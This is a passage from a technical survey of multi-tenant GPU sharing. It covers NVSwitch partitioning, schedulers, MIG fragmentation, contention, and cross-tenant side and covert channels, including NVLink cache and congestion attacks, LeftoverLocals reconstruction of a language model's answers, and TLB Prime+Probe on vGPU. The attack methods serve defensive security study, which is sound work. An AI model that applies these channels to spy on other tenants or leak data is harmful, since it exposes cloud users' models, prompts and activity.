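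While a tenant is using a GPU, the GPU's errors appear in the log of the tenant's virtual machine. The operator can monitor the GPU through a separate management connection instead of relying on the tenant to report problems. Without monitoring, a faulty GPU could go to the next tenant unnoticed. NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* notes that live migration does not work with passthrough, so an operator who needs to repair the host cannot move the tenant to another host without interrupting the tenant's work.

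When the tenant leaves, the hypervisor shuts down the virtual machine, removes the GPU's access to host memory and has Fabric Manager deactivate the partition. If the old memory permissions remained, a delayed transfer could overwrite memory that the host had already given to someone else. If the old partition remained active, Fabric Manager would not activate a new partition that includes the same GPU.

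The hypervisor then resets the GPU to stop any remaining work and remove the previous tenant's settings. Some virtual machines do this themselves as they shut down, but the hypervisor has to do it if they do not. A reset does not remove altered firmware, because the GPU reloads its firmware from permanent storage on the board. If a tenant changed that copy, it could be used to spy on every later tenant. GPU makers sign their firmware so that the hardware can reject altered versions. An operator can also compare the installed firmware with a trusted copy, or reinstall it between tenants.

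Resetting a GPU restarts its control circuits but does not necessarily overwrite the data in its memory, so the next tenant might be able to read the last one's model weights or prompts. Before reassigning the GPU, the operator should overwrite the memory or confirm that the driver or firmware has done so.

The scheduler should offer the GPU to another tenant only after the final checks are complete, because mistakes from the previous assignment can otherwise affect the next one. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, encountered this problem on a B300 server, where outdated partition records in Fabric Manager caused memory-mapping errors in tenants' virtual machines. They recommend that schedulers check the state of the fabric before assigning GPUs.

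### NVSwitch partitions and the B300

An operator can also give each tenant its own NVSwitches, but small tenants then lose bandwidth. On an A100 server with eight GPUs and six switches, a tenant with two GPUs gets one switch and can use only 2 of the 12 NVLinks on each GPU. A tenant with four GPUs gets three switches and 6 links per GPU. NVIDIA recommends the shared design, in which the service VM controls all the switches and tenants of both sizes get full bandwidth.

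The B300 server uses the shared design for confidential computing as well. It has eight GPUs and two NVSwitches, and the host's software programs the fabric before a tenant's virtual machine boots. Yin and Wang found 15 possible partitions: one with all eight GPUs, two with four, four with two and eight with one. Activating or deactivating a partition takes 10 to 20 seconds. A tenant who needs three GPUs has to take a partition of four or do without NVLink between some of them. The fixed partitions can also shut out a tenant when enough GPUs are free. If each half of the server holds a tenant with one GPU, six GPUs are free but neither four-GPU partition is available.

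Yin and Wang ran two tenants at the same time, each with two GPUs. Each tenant saw only its own GPUs and none of the host's management devices. In a two-GPU partition, data moved between the GPUs at 510 GB/s. Two tenants with four GPUs each also started side by side, but software problems prevented computing tests on them, and a Fabric Manager bug prevented a full test with all eight GPUs. The results come from single runs and do not show whether a tenant could infer its neighbour's activity from timing. Tenants have to trust the host's fabric software, because attestation does not yet cover it.

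Partitions in GB200 racks are more flexible. According to NVIDIA's *nvlink partition management*, an operator can combine any set of nodes within an NVLink domain. Each GPU belongs to at most one partition, and each link to one tenant. Changing partitions disrupts running work, so NVIDIA advises operators to pause users' jobs and make the change during a maintenance window.

### Attacks over links between GPUs

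Two tenants share a link if both can send data over the same connection between GPUs. Tenants in separate NVSwitch partitions use the same switch chips, but each has its own links. The three main studies of attacks over NVLink used older servers that connect GPUs directly, without NVSwitch, so their results may not apply to these partitions.

*Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on one GPU's cache from another GPU in the same server, an NVIDIA DGX-1 with eight P100 GPUs. When one GPU reads another's memory over NVLink, the data goes into the L2 cache of the GPU that owns the memory. A spy on GPU B can therefore reserve memory on GPU A, fill part of A's cache with its own data and time how long it takes to read that data again. A slow read means a program on GPU A has pushed the spy's data out of the cache.

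A classifier used these timings to identify, with 99.9% accuracy, which of six programs was running. The researchers could also tell whether a small neural network's hidden layer had 64, 128, 256 or 512 neurons, because larger layers displaced more of the spy's data. They ran these tests with no other programs on the GPUs, so accuracy might be lower on a busy server. The attack requires permission to reserve memory on the victim's GPU. A correctly programmed NVSwitch partition should prevent the attack, because the switches block access from other tenants' GPUs.

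Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Bridge*, measured congestion on the NVLink connection between two V100 GPUs. The receiver repeatedly copied 256 bytes and timed how long this took. Each copy took about 28,000 clock cycles when the link was quiet and 68,000 when the sender was moving data, a difference large enough for a covert channel. Four molecular simulation programs also produced visibly different traffic patterns, though the researchers had not yet trained a classifier to recognise them.

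Much the same team went further in *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025), using a DGX-1 and a Google Cloud machine with eight V100s. They tried to identify which of 18 simulation and machine-learning programs a victim was running. Using timing alone, their best classifier on the Google machine had an F1 score, which counts both missed and mistaken identifications, of 97% when the victim used two GPUs and 73% when it used eight. The team could also tell which of 50 cartoon characters a victim was rendering, a task where random guessing would be right 2% of the time. They scored 87% from timing alone and 92% with the help of NVLink traffic counters.

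The researchers also built covert channels, with the following best results:

| Study | GPUs | What carried the signal | Rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | P100 | L2 cache of one GPU, reached over NVLink | 3.95 MB/s | 1.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, *Beyond the Bridge* | V100 | Congestion on a shared link | 45.5 kbit/s | 3.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, *NVBleed* | P100 | Congestion on a shared link | 60.7 kbit/s | 1.9% |
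| Zhang and colleagues, *NVBleed* | V100 | Congestion on a shared link | 70.6 kbit/s | 4.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, *NVBleed* | V100 | NVLink traffic counters | 1.9 kbit/s | 7.5% |

The cache channel is more than 400 times as fast as the fastest congestion channel. Either could send a cryptographic key in well under a second, but sending the 140 GB of Llama-3-70B's weights would take about ten hours over the cache channel, at 3.95 MB/s, and about six months over the congestion channel, at 70.6 kbit/s.

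*NVBleed* also describes a leak between virtual machines whose GPUs are connected by a link that neither is using. The spy read a traffic counter on its own GPU, whose values rose and fell with the victim's traffic on another link. From this, the researchers identified the 50 characters with a score of 89%. But they had rented one Google instance with four GPUs and created both virtual machines inside it, so the experiment shows that the hardware can leak, not that Google places different customers on connected GPUs. The attack also needs access to the counters, which NVIDIA has let administrators restrict since 2019. The researchers argue that this may not help, because some clouds let tenants install an older driver.

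NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. If operators follow that rule, the cache and congestion attacks in the three studies should not work between customers, because the attacker needs access to the victim's GPU or link. The counter-based attack requires only a physical connection, so operators should also disable unused links between tenants. There is little evidence about leaks through the NVSwitch itself, and none of the studies tested whether tenants in separate partitions can detect each other's traffic inside it.

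### Separate GPUs, shared host memory

Tenants can still be connected through host memory after NVLink is removed. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker and a victim separate GPUs with separate IOMMUs. Both GPUs still used host memory behind the same memory controller, the circuit that handles reads and writes to main memory. The attacker timed reads of its own memory to detect delays caused by the victim's transfers.

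The delay depended mainly on how many different memory pages the victim used. At 4 GB/s, transfers spread over many pages slowed the attacker's reads by 80 nanoseconds, while transfers that reused a small area had almost no effect. This is probably because the victim's IOMMU has to look up more translations in host memory when the data covers more pages. Switching off the IOMMU removed the signal, but this is a poor defence because it also removes the protection against unauthorised DMA.

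Two cooperating tenants could send 20 bits per second through this channel with almost no errors. An attacker could also estimate the length of each answer a neighbour's language model gave, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between estimated and actual lengths. For models that give short refusals, the attacker could tell whether the model had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%.

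The attack works only when the victim sends data to host memory steadily, for example because the model does not fit on the GPU. It failed against a production serving system that sent data in short bursts, and against about a third of new victim processes. Song and colleagues demonstrated the channel between processes, containers and Unix users, but not between virtual machines. When they placed the two tenants on different memory controllers, the victim changed the attacker's read times by less than a nanosecond. An operator with a two-socket server could therefore reduce this leak by giving each tenant the GPUs and memory of a separate socket.

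### Software and controllers that reach many tenants

Fabric Manager, the fabric's control software, decides which GPUs can communicate. An attacker who took it over could connect one tenant's GPU to another's or cut off all the GPUs, without needing a side channel. A PCIe pool has a similar weak point because its management software could attach a GPU to the wrong host. NVIDIA's shared design keeps the switches out of tenants' virtual machines. The cloud platform OpenNebula follows this design by running a service VM on each host and giving tenants only the GPUs.

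Tenants still have some contact with Fabric Manager, because on H100 and later servers their GPUs send it special packets over NVLink to request configuration changes. NVIDIA chose this method so operators would not have to build a connection between the tenant's virtual machine and the service VM. It also lets untrusted tenants send messages to a program that controls everyone's links, so a bug in how Fabric Manager reads those messages could be serious. Operators often have to write their own software to request partitions, and errors in that software could also break isolation.

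A failure can affect many tenants even without an attacker. If the service VM crashes, existing tenants can continue, but the operator cannot start or end partitions until the VM restarts. The restart affects active partitions because the software reinitialises the switches.

In GB200 systems, one controller manages a whole NVLink domain. According to NVIDIA's manual for its NVLink switches, this controller runs the global fabric manager and the software that manages the links, and administrators can operate it through a command line or over the network. Someone who stole an administrator's credentials could therefore affect tenants on many servers. Operators should keep these interfaces on a network that tenants cannot reach and limit which accounts can change partitions.

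Servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small computer on the motherboard that works even when the main processors are off. Administrators use it to restart the server, monitor hardware and install firmware. An attacker who controlled it could shut down the host for every tenant, and might be able to install altered firmware that remains after the operator reinstalls the hypervisor. If many servers share a management password, an attacker who steals it could gain access to all of them. Separate credentials for each server limit that damage, and checking the controller's firmware between tenants makes tampering easier to detect.

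## How schedulers fill GPUs, and what tenants lose to contention

A scheduler is software that assigns waiting jobs to hardware. It decides which job starts next, on which node (a server in the cluster), on which GPU or part of a GPU, alongside which other jobs, and for how long. Operators want as little idle hardware as possible, but running more jobs on a shared GPU makes it harder to give tenants the predictable speed they want.

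### How Kubernetes describes GPUs

Kubernetes originally allocated GPUs by count. A program called a device plugin reported how many GPUs a node had, and a pod requested one or more. Kubernetes' *DRA Driver for NVIDIA GPUs Overview* explains that under this system a pod gets whole units or nothing, and its request cannot specify sharing, a minimum amount of memory or how the GPUs connect to each other. An administrator can present time-sliced replicas or MIG instances as whole units, but has to set them up before any job requests them.

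With Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA), users describe the GPU they need instead of just giving a number. A driver on each node lists the devices and their properties, such as model and memory size. A user writes a resource claim, such as one for any GPU with at least 40 GB, and the scheduler looks for a match. Users can also request a MIG profile, time-slicing or an MPS limit in the claim, which the driver then sets up. AMD's *Reimagining GPU Allocation in Kubernetes* describes a similar driver for AMD hardware that lets users request an MI300X by name instead of taking whichever AMD GPU is free.

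The core of DRA became generally available in version 1.34, which Kubernetes (2025) announced in September 2025. Users can also list alternatives in order of preference, such as an H100 or, failing that, an A100. This feature became stable in version 1.36, according to Kubernetes (2026). Version 1.37, which Kubernetes announced in September 2026, can serve old-style requests through DRA, so operators can switch to DRA without rewriting their users' jobs. It also has stable support for device taints, which keep jobs off a GPU unless they explicitly accept the taint. Operators can use taints to withdraw a faulty GPU or reserve one for a single team.

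Support for divided GPUs is less mature. Partitioning a GPU on demand reached beta in Kubernetes 1.36, but the Kubernetes release notes for version 25.12.0 of NVIDIA's DRA driver describe on-demand MIG as an alpha feature that needs an H100 or newer. NVIDIA donated the driver to a vendor-neutral foundation in March 2026. Kubernetes 1.37 added a check, off by default, that stops the scheduler from combining incompatible MIG and vGPU profiles on one GPU.

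Another recent feature, consumable capacity, lets unrelated pods each claim part of a device, such as 10 GB of its memory. Last Week in Kubernetes Development explains that the scheduler keeps the total claimed within the device's capacity. This check controls which jobs may start, but a running program could still allocate more than it claimed unless the operator also sets a limit on the GPU itself.

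### Packing and fragmentation

The simplest way to save GPUs is bin-packing, which fills partly used GPUs before starting on empty ones. NVIDIA's Run:ai scheduler uses it. Suppose a cluster has two GPUs, two jobs that each need half a GPU and a third job that needs a whole one. Bin-packing puts the two small jobs together, so all three can run. A scheduler that spreads jobs out gives each small job its own GPU, and the large job has to wait. However, the small jobs run faster when spread out because they don't compete with each other.

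Bin-packing can still leave free capacity fragmented into pieces that are too small or badly placed for waiting jobs. Fragmentation Gradient Descent, a method from 2023, places each job where it estimates the least free capacity will become unusable for the cluster's usual mix of jobs. *OrigaMIG* (Siavashi and Momtazpour, 2026) reports that the method cut the number of unallocated GPUs by up to 49% on a 6,200-GPU cluster, which put 290 more GPUs to use than existing schedulers did. But the method assumes that a job can take any free fraction of a GPU, whereas MIG instances can start only at certain positions.

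An example with two 80 GB A100s shows why these positions matter. Each GPU has eight memory slices, numbered 0 to 7. According to *An Online Fragmentation-Aware GPU Scheduler for Multi-Tenant MIG-based Clouds* (Zambianco, Fasol and Doriguzzi-Corin, 2025), a GPU places its smallest instances, 1g.10gb, in an order that begins with positions 6, 4, 5 and 0. If each GPU receives four of these instances and the tenants at positions 6 and 5 then leave, the instances at positions 0 and 4 remain.

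The next tenant wants a 3g.40gb instance, which needs three compute slices and four memory slices. The two GPUs together have 10 free compute slices and 12 free memory slices, and each GPU alone has enough of both. But a 3g.40gb instance can start only at position 0 or 4, and small instances occupy both positions on both GPUs, so the scheduler has to reject the job. If all four small instances were on one GPU, the other could host two 3g.40gb instances.

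Zambianco and colleagues measure this damage with a fragmentation score. For each profile that needs no more slices than the GPU has free, they check every permitted starting position. If existing instances occupy some but not all of the slices that the new instance would need there, they add the profile's number of memory slices to the score. For either GPU in the example, the calculation is:

| Profile | Permitted starts | Partly occupied | Memory slices | Added to score |
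|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1g.10gb | 0 to 6 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 1g.20gb | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 0 and 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2g.20gb | 0, 2, 4 | 0 and 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3g.40gb | 0, 4 | 0 and 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4g.40gb | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The score is 20, while an empty GPU scores 0. The scheduler calculates how much a new job would raise each GPU's score and picks the GPU with the smallest increase. Suppose the cluster also has an empty GPU and a request arrives for another 1g.10gb instance. On a GPU from the example, the instance would go to position 6 and block one more starting position for a 1g.20gb instance, which adds 2. On the empty GPU, it would block one starting position for a 1g.20gb instance and one for a 3g.40gb instance, which adds at least 6. The scheduler therefore uses the fragmented GPU and leaves the other empty.

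In simulations with 100 A100s, this method accepted nearly every request at all loads, while best-fit packing and even spreading rejected more as load rose. Load here counts every request so far, including those for finished jobs, so the cluster was less full than the load figures imply. The method also accepted the most jobs in a replay of 7,064 requests from an Alibaba trace, although 45% of them needed a whole GPU, which left the scheduler little choice about where to place them.

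Unlike this scheduler, OrigaMIG moves running jobs. It uses live migration, which MIG-backed vGPUs support if the destination has an instance of the same profile. OrigaMIG places most requests with a quick rule. When a request does not fit or the GPUs become fragmented, it solves an optimisation problem for up to 16 servers at a time and moves virtual machines to match the solution. The objective is to accept as many requests as possible with few active servers and few migrations.

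In a simulation of 128 servers with 256 GPUs, OrigaMIG kept up to 12.5% fewer servers active than the default placement and accepted up to 7.8 percentage points more of the requested GPU memory. An earlier method that also moves jobs saved up to 9.1% of the servers, so most of the benefit comes from migration itself. The earlier method needed fewer servers than OrigaMIG in the three of eleven scenarios where virtual machines were largest relative to their GPUs.

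### Choosing a MIG profile

These schedulers give tenants the profile they ask for, but tenants may ask for too much. How large an instance a job needs depends on how much it speeds up with more slices. Villarrubia and colleagues measure this as

efficiency = time on one slice ÷ (number of slices × time on that many slices).

An efficiency of 1 means that doubling the slices halves the running time. On an A100, the clustering program KMeans took 16.27 seconds on one slice, 5.56 on two and 3.68 on all seven, so its efficiency was 1.46 with two slices and 0.63 with seven. A sorting program took 4.23 seconds on two slices and 3.75 on seven, so the five extra slices saved about half a second.

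Compute is only part of what a job needs. In tests on an A100, CERN's *Efficient Access to Shared GPU Resources* found that training a model took about 1.8 times as long in a 3g.20gb instance as in a 7g.40gb one. The smaller instance had three sevenths of the compute, so a job limited only by compute would be expected to take about 2.3 times as long. A particle simulation came close to that, at about 2.2 times.

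A scheduler can also choose the profile itself. MISO, which Siavashi and Momtazpour describe, first runs jobs together under MPS and uses their speeds to predict the best MIG division. Average job completion time was 49% lower than on undivided GPUs but only 16% lower than with the best fixed division, so much of the benefit came from dividing the GPU at all. On a cluster of 24 A100s, MIG-serving, which chooses instances for groups of AI services, needed up to 40% fewer GPUs than fixed allocations.

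### Oversubscription and preemption

Oversubscription means promising tenants more capacity than exists, on the assumption that they will not all use it at once. It usually depends on preemption, stopping or pausing one job so that another can use its GPU. Alibaba relies on preemption when it lends idle GPUs to cheaper, interruptible jobs. The aim is to fill every idle GPU without delaying the tenants who paid for a guarantee. When a cheaper job is interrupted, it loses any work it has done since it last saved its state.

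Serving systems can use preemption on a much shorter timescale. In a marketplace with hundreds of models, most get few requests but must still answer promptly. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 94% of 779 models on Alibaba's platform received only 1.35% of the requests but took up 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs. The system it describes is designed to serve all models on as few GPUs as possible while meeting a latency target for each token.

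Earlier systems could load a different model onto a GPU only after the current request had finished. Xiang and colleagues calculated why this saves little. If M models each receive λ requests per second at random times, and a request takes T seconds, the expected number of models in use at any moment is

M × (1 − e^(−λT)).

For 100 models that each receive 0.037 requests per second and take 16.79 seconds per request, the system would need about 46 GPUs, or roughly one for every two models, to handle fewer than four requests per second in total.

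Aegaeon can switch a GPU from one model to another between tokens. Some GPUs handle only prefill, taking requests roughly in order of arrival but grouping those for the same model. Others handle decode and give each model a turn. When a model's turn ends, its KV cache moves to host memory until the model runs again. Without optimisation, a switch can take tens of seconds. Aegaeon reuses parts of the serving software that are already running, loads the next model's weights early and overlaps transfers with computation, which cuts the delay by up to 97%, to less than a second.

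On 16 H800 GPUs, Aegaeon sustained 2 to 2.5 times the request rate of ServerlessLLM, which switches models only between requests. It served up to 70 models, or seven per decode GPU, but about 4.4 per GPU when the six prefill GPUs are included. These tests allowed ten seconds for the first token and 100 milliseconds for each later one. With limits of two seconds and 20 milliseconds, Aegaeon no longer outperformed MuxServe, which avoids switching delays by keeping models permanently in memory.

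In production, Aegaeon cut the number of GPUs needed for 47 models by 82%, from 1,192 to 213. Average utilisation rose to 48%, from between 13% and 34% on the dedicated GPUs that Xiang and colleagues used for comparison. Because each model had its own GPUs in that comparison, a simpler form of pooling would have achieved part of the saving.

*Prism* (Yu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studied request traces from several providers and found that demand comes in bursts. On average, 23% to 50% of models were active at a time, and the set of active models changed 54 to 766 times per hour. Fixed memory shares waste space when a model is idle, while swapping whole models in and out causes long delays when two are busy at once.

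Prism combines the two approaches by moving memory between models. Each model reserves a large range of virtual addresses but receives physical memory only when needed, in 2 MB blocks. Prism can shrink a lightly used model's KV cache or remove an idle model's weights to make room for a busy one. It places models to balance memory demand across GPUs and prioritises the requests closest to their deadlines.

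In tests with 58 models on up to 32 H100s, Prism met the same latency targets as the best earlier system for as little as half the cost, or handled up to 3.5 times as many requests. Companies use its memory driver in clusters totalling more than 10,000 GPUs, but they may not all use its scheduling.

In both Aegaeon and Prism, the operator's serving software runs the models. Customers who only send prompts cannot launch their own GPU kernels, so they have fewer ways to interfere with one another than tenants who run their own programs.

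### Contention on the GPU

Jobs that run side by side can compete for memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second. They can also push each other's data out of the cache, so both must read from memory more often, which takes even more bandwidth. Under time-slicing, a tenant may start its turn with the cache full of another tenant's data.

Villarrubia and colleagues ran pairs of programs on an A30, a smaller data-centre GPU, and compared each program's running time with its time alone. If two equally long programs took turns, each would be expected to slow down by a factor of 2. Pairs that used memory heavily slowed down by a factor of slightly less than 2 under time-slicing, 1.5 to 2 under MIG and as much as 2.5 under MPS. MPS was therefore worse than taking turns for these programs, even though neither program in a pair came close to filling the GPU when running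 alone.

Other pairs did better under MPS. HotSpot, which simulates heat, and a ray-tracing program took 88 seconds when run one after the other, 92 seconds side by side on two MIG instances, and 61 seconds side by side under MPS. Ray tracing makes heavy use of the L2 cache, and its half of the cache under MIG was too small. Under MPS it could also use the part that HotSpot left free. A scheduler therefore needs to take into account which resources a job uses as well as how much of the GPU it fills.

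Schieffer and colleagues ran seven copies of the same program at once on an H100. Average throughput was about 1.4 times that of running the copies one after another on the whole GPU. A fluid simulation and a database search gained the most, at 2.4 and 2.5 times with MIG, because each had left most of the GPU idle. Two programs that already used the GPU well became up to 5% slower.

MIG instances on the same GPU share its power limit. One copy of a language-model training job stayed below the H100's 700-watt limit, but seven copies in separate MIG instances exceeded it, and the GPU lowered its clock speed for all of them. One tenant's heavy computation can therefore slow another tenant's work, even when their compute and memory are separate.

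### NVIDIA's comparison of time-slicing and MIG

In March 2026, NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* compared time-slicing and MIG for a voice assistant. A language model had one A100 to itself. Speech recognition and speech synthesis shared a second A100, either by taking turns (time-slicing) or by each running on its own 3g.40gb instance (MIG). The system handled about 1.00 requests per second per GPU with MIG and 0.76 with time-slicing. Speech synthesis was faster with time-slicing, taking 144.7 milliseconds compared with 168.2 with MIG, probably because it could use the whole GPU whenever speech recognition was idle.

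NVIDIA recommends MIG for production and says time-slicing reduces throughput by 32%. But throughput was 1.00 with MIG and 0.76 with time-slicing, which is a loss of 24%, and the 32% matches MIG's gain over time-slicing. It is also unclear how much of the difference came from sharing. The language model was the bottleneck and had its own GPU in both tests, so the way the other two models shared a GPU should have had little effect on throughput.

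### Contention outside the GPU

Tenants on one host also share the path between CPU and GPU, usually PCIe. If two tenants load model weights at the same time, each gets less bandwidth. Some newer systems use a faster link, NVLink-C2C, but MIG does not divide that either. Schieffer and colleagues found that a program in the smallest MIG instance could use the link's full bandwidth from GPU to CPU if its kernels accessed host memory directly, but ordinary copy commands were limited to about an eighth of the bandwidth they reached without MIG.

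Contention for the link between host memory and the GPU matters most for models whose weights are kept in host memory. *C2CServe* (2026) fetches weights over this link during inference, and throughput fell when models in different MIG instances fetched weights at the same time. Larger models caused more interference. Its scheduler avoids placing the most demanding models together and adjusts how much data each model fetches at a time.

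Contention for the CPU can be even more harmful. *Blink* (2026) describes a test in which an H100 served Llama-3 8B while a file-compression program ran on the host's CPU. Throughput fell by a factor of 3.8, and the time to the first token for the slowest 1% of requests rose up to 139-fold. The serving program must prepare work for the GPU at every step, so the GPU is left idle when that program is delayed. The compression program also competed for the CPU's caches and memory, so reserving separate CPU cores for each tenant may not be enough.

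### Deliberate abuse

The programs in these tests were not trying to harm one another, and a hostile tenant could cause larger slowdowns. The simplest abuse is to hoard memory, which plain time-slicing does not prevent. Deleting the hoarder's job frees the memory, but by then other tenants have already had failures.

A tenant can also hold on to the compute units (SMs). Under MPS, Villarrubia and colleagues found that a large matrix multiplication took over the SMs and more than doubled the running time of some programs sharing the GPU. Limiting it to 70% of the SMs and the other program to 30% largely solved the problem. Time-slicing interrupts long kernels, but it allocates turns by program, so a tenant with three busy programs gets three quarters of the GPU's time if its only neighbour runs one.

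Quotas limit how much each team or customer can take in total. The KAI Scheduler, which Canonical describes as an addition to Kubernetes, arranges teams in a hierarchy of queues and gives each a GPU quota. A quota that counts only compute can undercharge a customer. On an 80 GB A100, four 1g.20gb instances use all of the memory but only four of the seven compute slices, so their owner pays for 57% of the GPU even though nobody else can use the rest. If the charge is based on whichever share is larger, compute or memory, the owner pays for the whole GPU.

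Tenants can also reserve GPUs they do not use, or label all their jobs as urgent. Limits on idle time and a separate quota for high-priority work make both less attractive. Fragmentation offers another opportunity, because two of the smallest MIG instances, in the wrong positions, can prevent anyone from getting a 40 GB instance on that GPU. The following limits address each kind of abuse:

| Abuse | Limits that stop or reduce it | What is not enough |
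|---|---|---|
| Hoarding GPU memory | MIG, vGPU's fixed shares, MPS memory limits | Time-slicing alone, or a check only when the job starts |
| Filling the SMs with long kernels | MIG, MPS static partitions, MPS caps that add up to no more than 100%, interruption at the end of a time slice | MPS without caps |
| Running many programs to get more turns | MIG, vGPU with equal or fixed shares | Time-slicing between containers |
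| Choosing profiles that exploit the quota | Charging for the larger share of compute or memory | Counting jobs or compute slices |
| Reserving idle GPUs | Time-based quotas, taking back idle GPUs | A limit on the number of GPUs alone |
| Blocking large MIG instances with small ones | Fragmentation-aware placement, live migration | Checking only the total free slices |
| Overloading the CPU–GPU link or power supply | Separate GPUs and links | MIG |

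## What leaks when tenants take turns

Under time-slicing, a tenant has the whole GPU for a few milliseconds before the next tenant takes over. A hostile tenant can learn about its neighbours by examining what the last turn left on the chip or by measuring how long the turns last. A turn may leave behind data, such as numbers from a language model's calculations, or only traces of activity, such as missing cache entries.

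### Data left in local memory

Each compute unit of a GPU has a small, fast memory that programs manage themselves. NVIDIA calls it shared memory, and several other vendors call it local memory. A kernel uses it to store data it needs repeatedly, such as part of a matrix, and leaves the data there when it finishes. Unless the GPU erases the data, the next kernel on that compute unit can read it, even if that kernel belongs to another tenant. Page tables do not prevent this, because they control access to the GPU's main memory, not to local memory.

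Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) disclosed that GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD could let one program read data that another had left in local memory. The security company tested 11 devices from seven vendors with a pair of programs. One filled local memory with a known value, and the other looked for that value by reading local memory without writing to it first. On affected devices this worked between different users and between containers. Google later found the flaw on some Imagination GPUs, although the Imagination GPUs that Trail of Bits tested had shown only zeros.

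The NVIDIA and Intel GPUs tested also showed only zeros, and NVIDIA confirmed that its devices were not affected. NVIDIA may have fixed the problem earlier. The paper *LeftoverLocals* (2024) cites older academic work that found such leaks on NVIDIA GPUs, including in virtualised environments.

The researchers spied on a chat with a language model to show what an attacker could gain. The victim ran an openly available model with 7 billion weights on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a consumer card with about 5 MB of local memory in total. The attacker ran as a separate process on the same machine. Each of the model's 33 layers left up to 5.5 MB behind, or about 181 MB per query.

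About 80 MB of this was weights. The researchers reasoned that an attacker could compare these with published models, identify the victim's model and download the rest. They assumed this step would be easy and did not test it. The attacker would then need only the input to the model's last layer, which multiplies a short list of numbers (4 KB) by a large matrix of weights (128 MB) to choose the next token. The attacker already has the matrix, which is too big for local memory, from the download. The whole list fits in local memory, so the attacker can copy it from there, repeat the multiplication and get the same token.

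The researchers did this for every token and reconstructed the model's answer with few errors. A token appeared twice if the attacker's kernel ran twice in a row, and went missing if the kernel ran too late. Sometimes the attacker got a word with a similar meaning instead of the correct one, such as the name of a different technology company.

To make the demonstration easier, the researchers replaced one of the victim's multiplication routines with a more typical one that keeps the whole list in local memory, although they believed a more complicated attack would work without this change. The method also requires a published model, because an attacker cannot download the last layer of a proprietary one. Trail of Bits thought many cloud systems were probably safe because they rarely shared GPUs in this way, but it had no conclusive evidence.

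### What the vendors fixed

By the time of the disclosure in January 2024, Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 chips, but a MacBook Air with an M2 was still vulnerable. Qualcomm had patched some devices, and Imagination had released a fix the month before.

AMD's fix matters most for data centres, and it took longer. AMD began releasing updates in May 2024, according to its *GPU Memory Leaks*. They add an operating mode that clears registers between processes and stops processes from running on the GPU in parallel. Registers are the even smaller stores that hold the numbers a thread is working on. Hosts that share an MI300X between virtual machines received the update in May 2024, but those with an MI210 didn't receive it until June 2025. The mode is off by default, so operators also have to switch it on after installing the update. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* prescribes the same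 mode for a related flaw in registers.

The timing of the clearing matters too. Trail of Bits found that one set of open-source drivers for AMD GPUs already cleared local memory, but with a separate kernel, so an attacker's kernel could run between the victim's kernel and the clearing kernel. The GPU therefore has to finish a kernel and clear its local memory as one indivisible step. Phoronix's *AMD "Cleaner Shader" Coming For GFX11.0.3 GPUs To Help Ensure User/App Isolation* describes a later AMD feature in which the driver loads a small piece of GPU code that clears local memory and registers between workloads.

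AMD has since disclosed more flaws of this kind. In 2025, AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* reported that its Linux drivers did not always clear main GPU memory before another process could read it, though its Instinct data-centre GPUs were not affected. AMD (2026) reported in May that firmware on the MI210, MI300X and MI325X did not properly clean up registers shared between virtual machines. To exploit this, an attacker needed administrator rights in a virtual machine, and cloud customers usually have those rights in their own. AMD had released the fixes in June 2025, so operators who had updated promptly were already protected.

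### Prime+Probe

Even if a GPU erases all of a tenant's data, the tenant's activity may still have changed what the caches and TLBs hold. An attacker can detect these changes with Prime+Probe, the general method behind Dutta and colleagues' cache attack over NVLink. The attacker fills part of a shared cache or TLB with its own entries (prime), waits while the victim runs, then times its accesses to those entries (probe).

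Suppose part of a TLB holds eight address translations, and an attacker fills it with its own. If the victim then uses three addresses that belong in the same part, their translations replace three of the attacker's. When the attacker reads its eight addresses again on its next turn, five reads are fast and three are slow, because the GPU has to search the page tables for the three missing translations. The attacker learns how much the victim used that part of the TLB, but doesn't see the victim's addresses or data.

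### The attack on vGPU

Jin and colleagues used Prime+Probe to spy on one virtual machine from another through NVIDIA's vGPU. Many side channels depend on two programs competing for the same hardware at the same time, and vGPU rules these out because the virtual machines take turns on the GPU. The attacker therefore needs a trace of the victim's activity that lasts until the attacker's turn.

Caches keep such a record only briefly. The researchers' GPU, an NVIDIA A10, has 6 MB of L2 cache, and a program can replace all of it many times in a turn of a few milliseconds. The last-level TLB has 2,048 entries, each covering 1 MB of addresses when memory pages are small. That adds up to 2 GB, so a victim rarely overwrites every entry.

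Researchers have worked out which addresses go to which part of the TLB, but not the equivalent rule for the cache. Programs on a vGPU used the same virtual addresses each time they ran, even with address randomisation switched on, so the same activity leaves similar traces and is easier to recognise.

vGPU did make the attack harder in one respect. NVIDIA's CUDA software normally uses large memory pages, and with these an attacker would need 64 GB of memory to fill any chosen part of the TLB. The A10 has only 24 GB. Jin and colleagues obtained smaller pages through a graphics interface, which reduced the requirement to 2 GB, well within an ordinary tenant's share. One round of probing and refilling took about 0.1 ms, while even the shortest turn lasted about 1 ms.

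Jin and colleagues tested the attack on their own server, giving each virtual machine 8 GB as in one of Microsoft Azure's products. In the first case study, the victim played the shooting game Counter-Strike 2 in the cloud. The TLB was much busier when the victim's character moved than when it stood still, so the attacker could tell when the victim was lying in wait. By moving around near likely hiding places and comparing the traces, the attacker could also locate the victim. On each of four maps, this identified the correct hiding place out of six. The researchers had to choose a threshold for each map in advance, and they reported results for only one hiding place per map.

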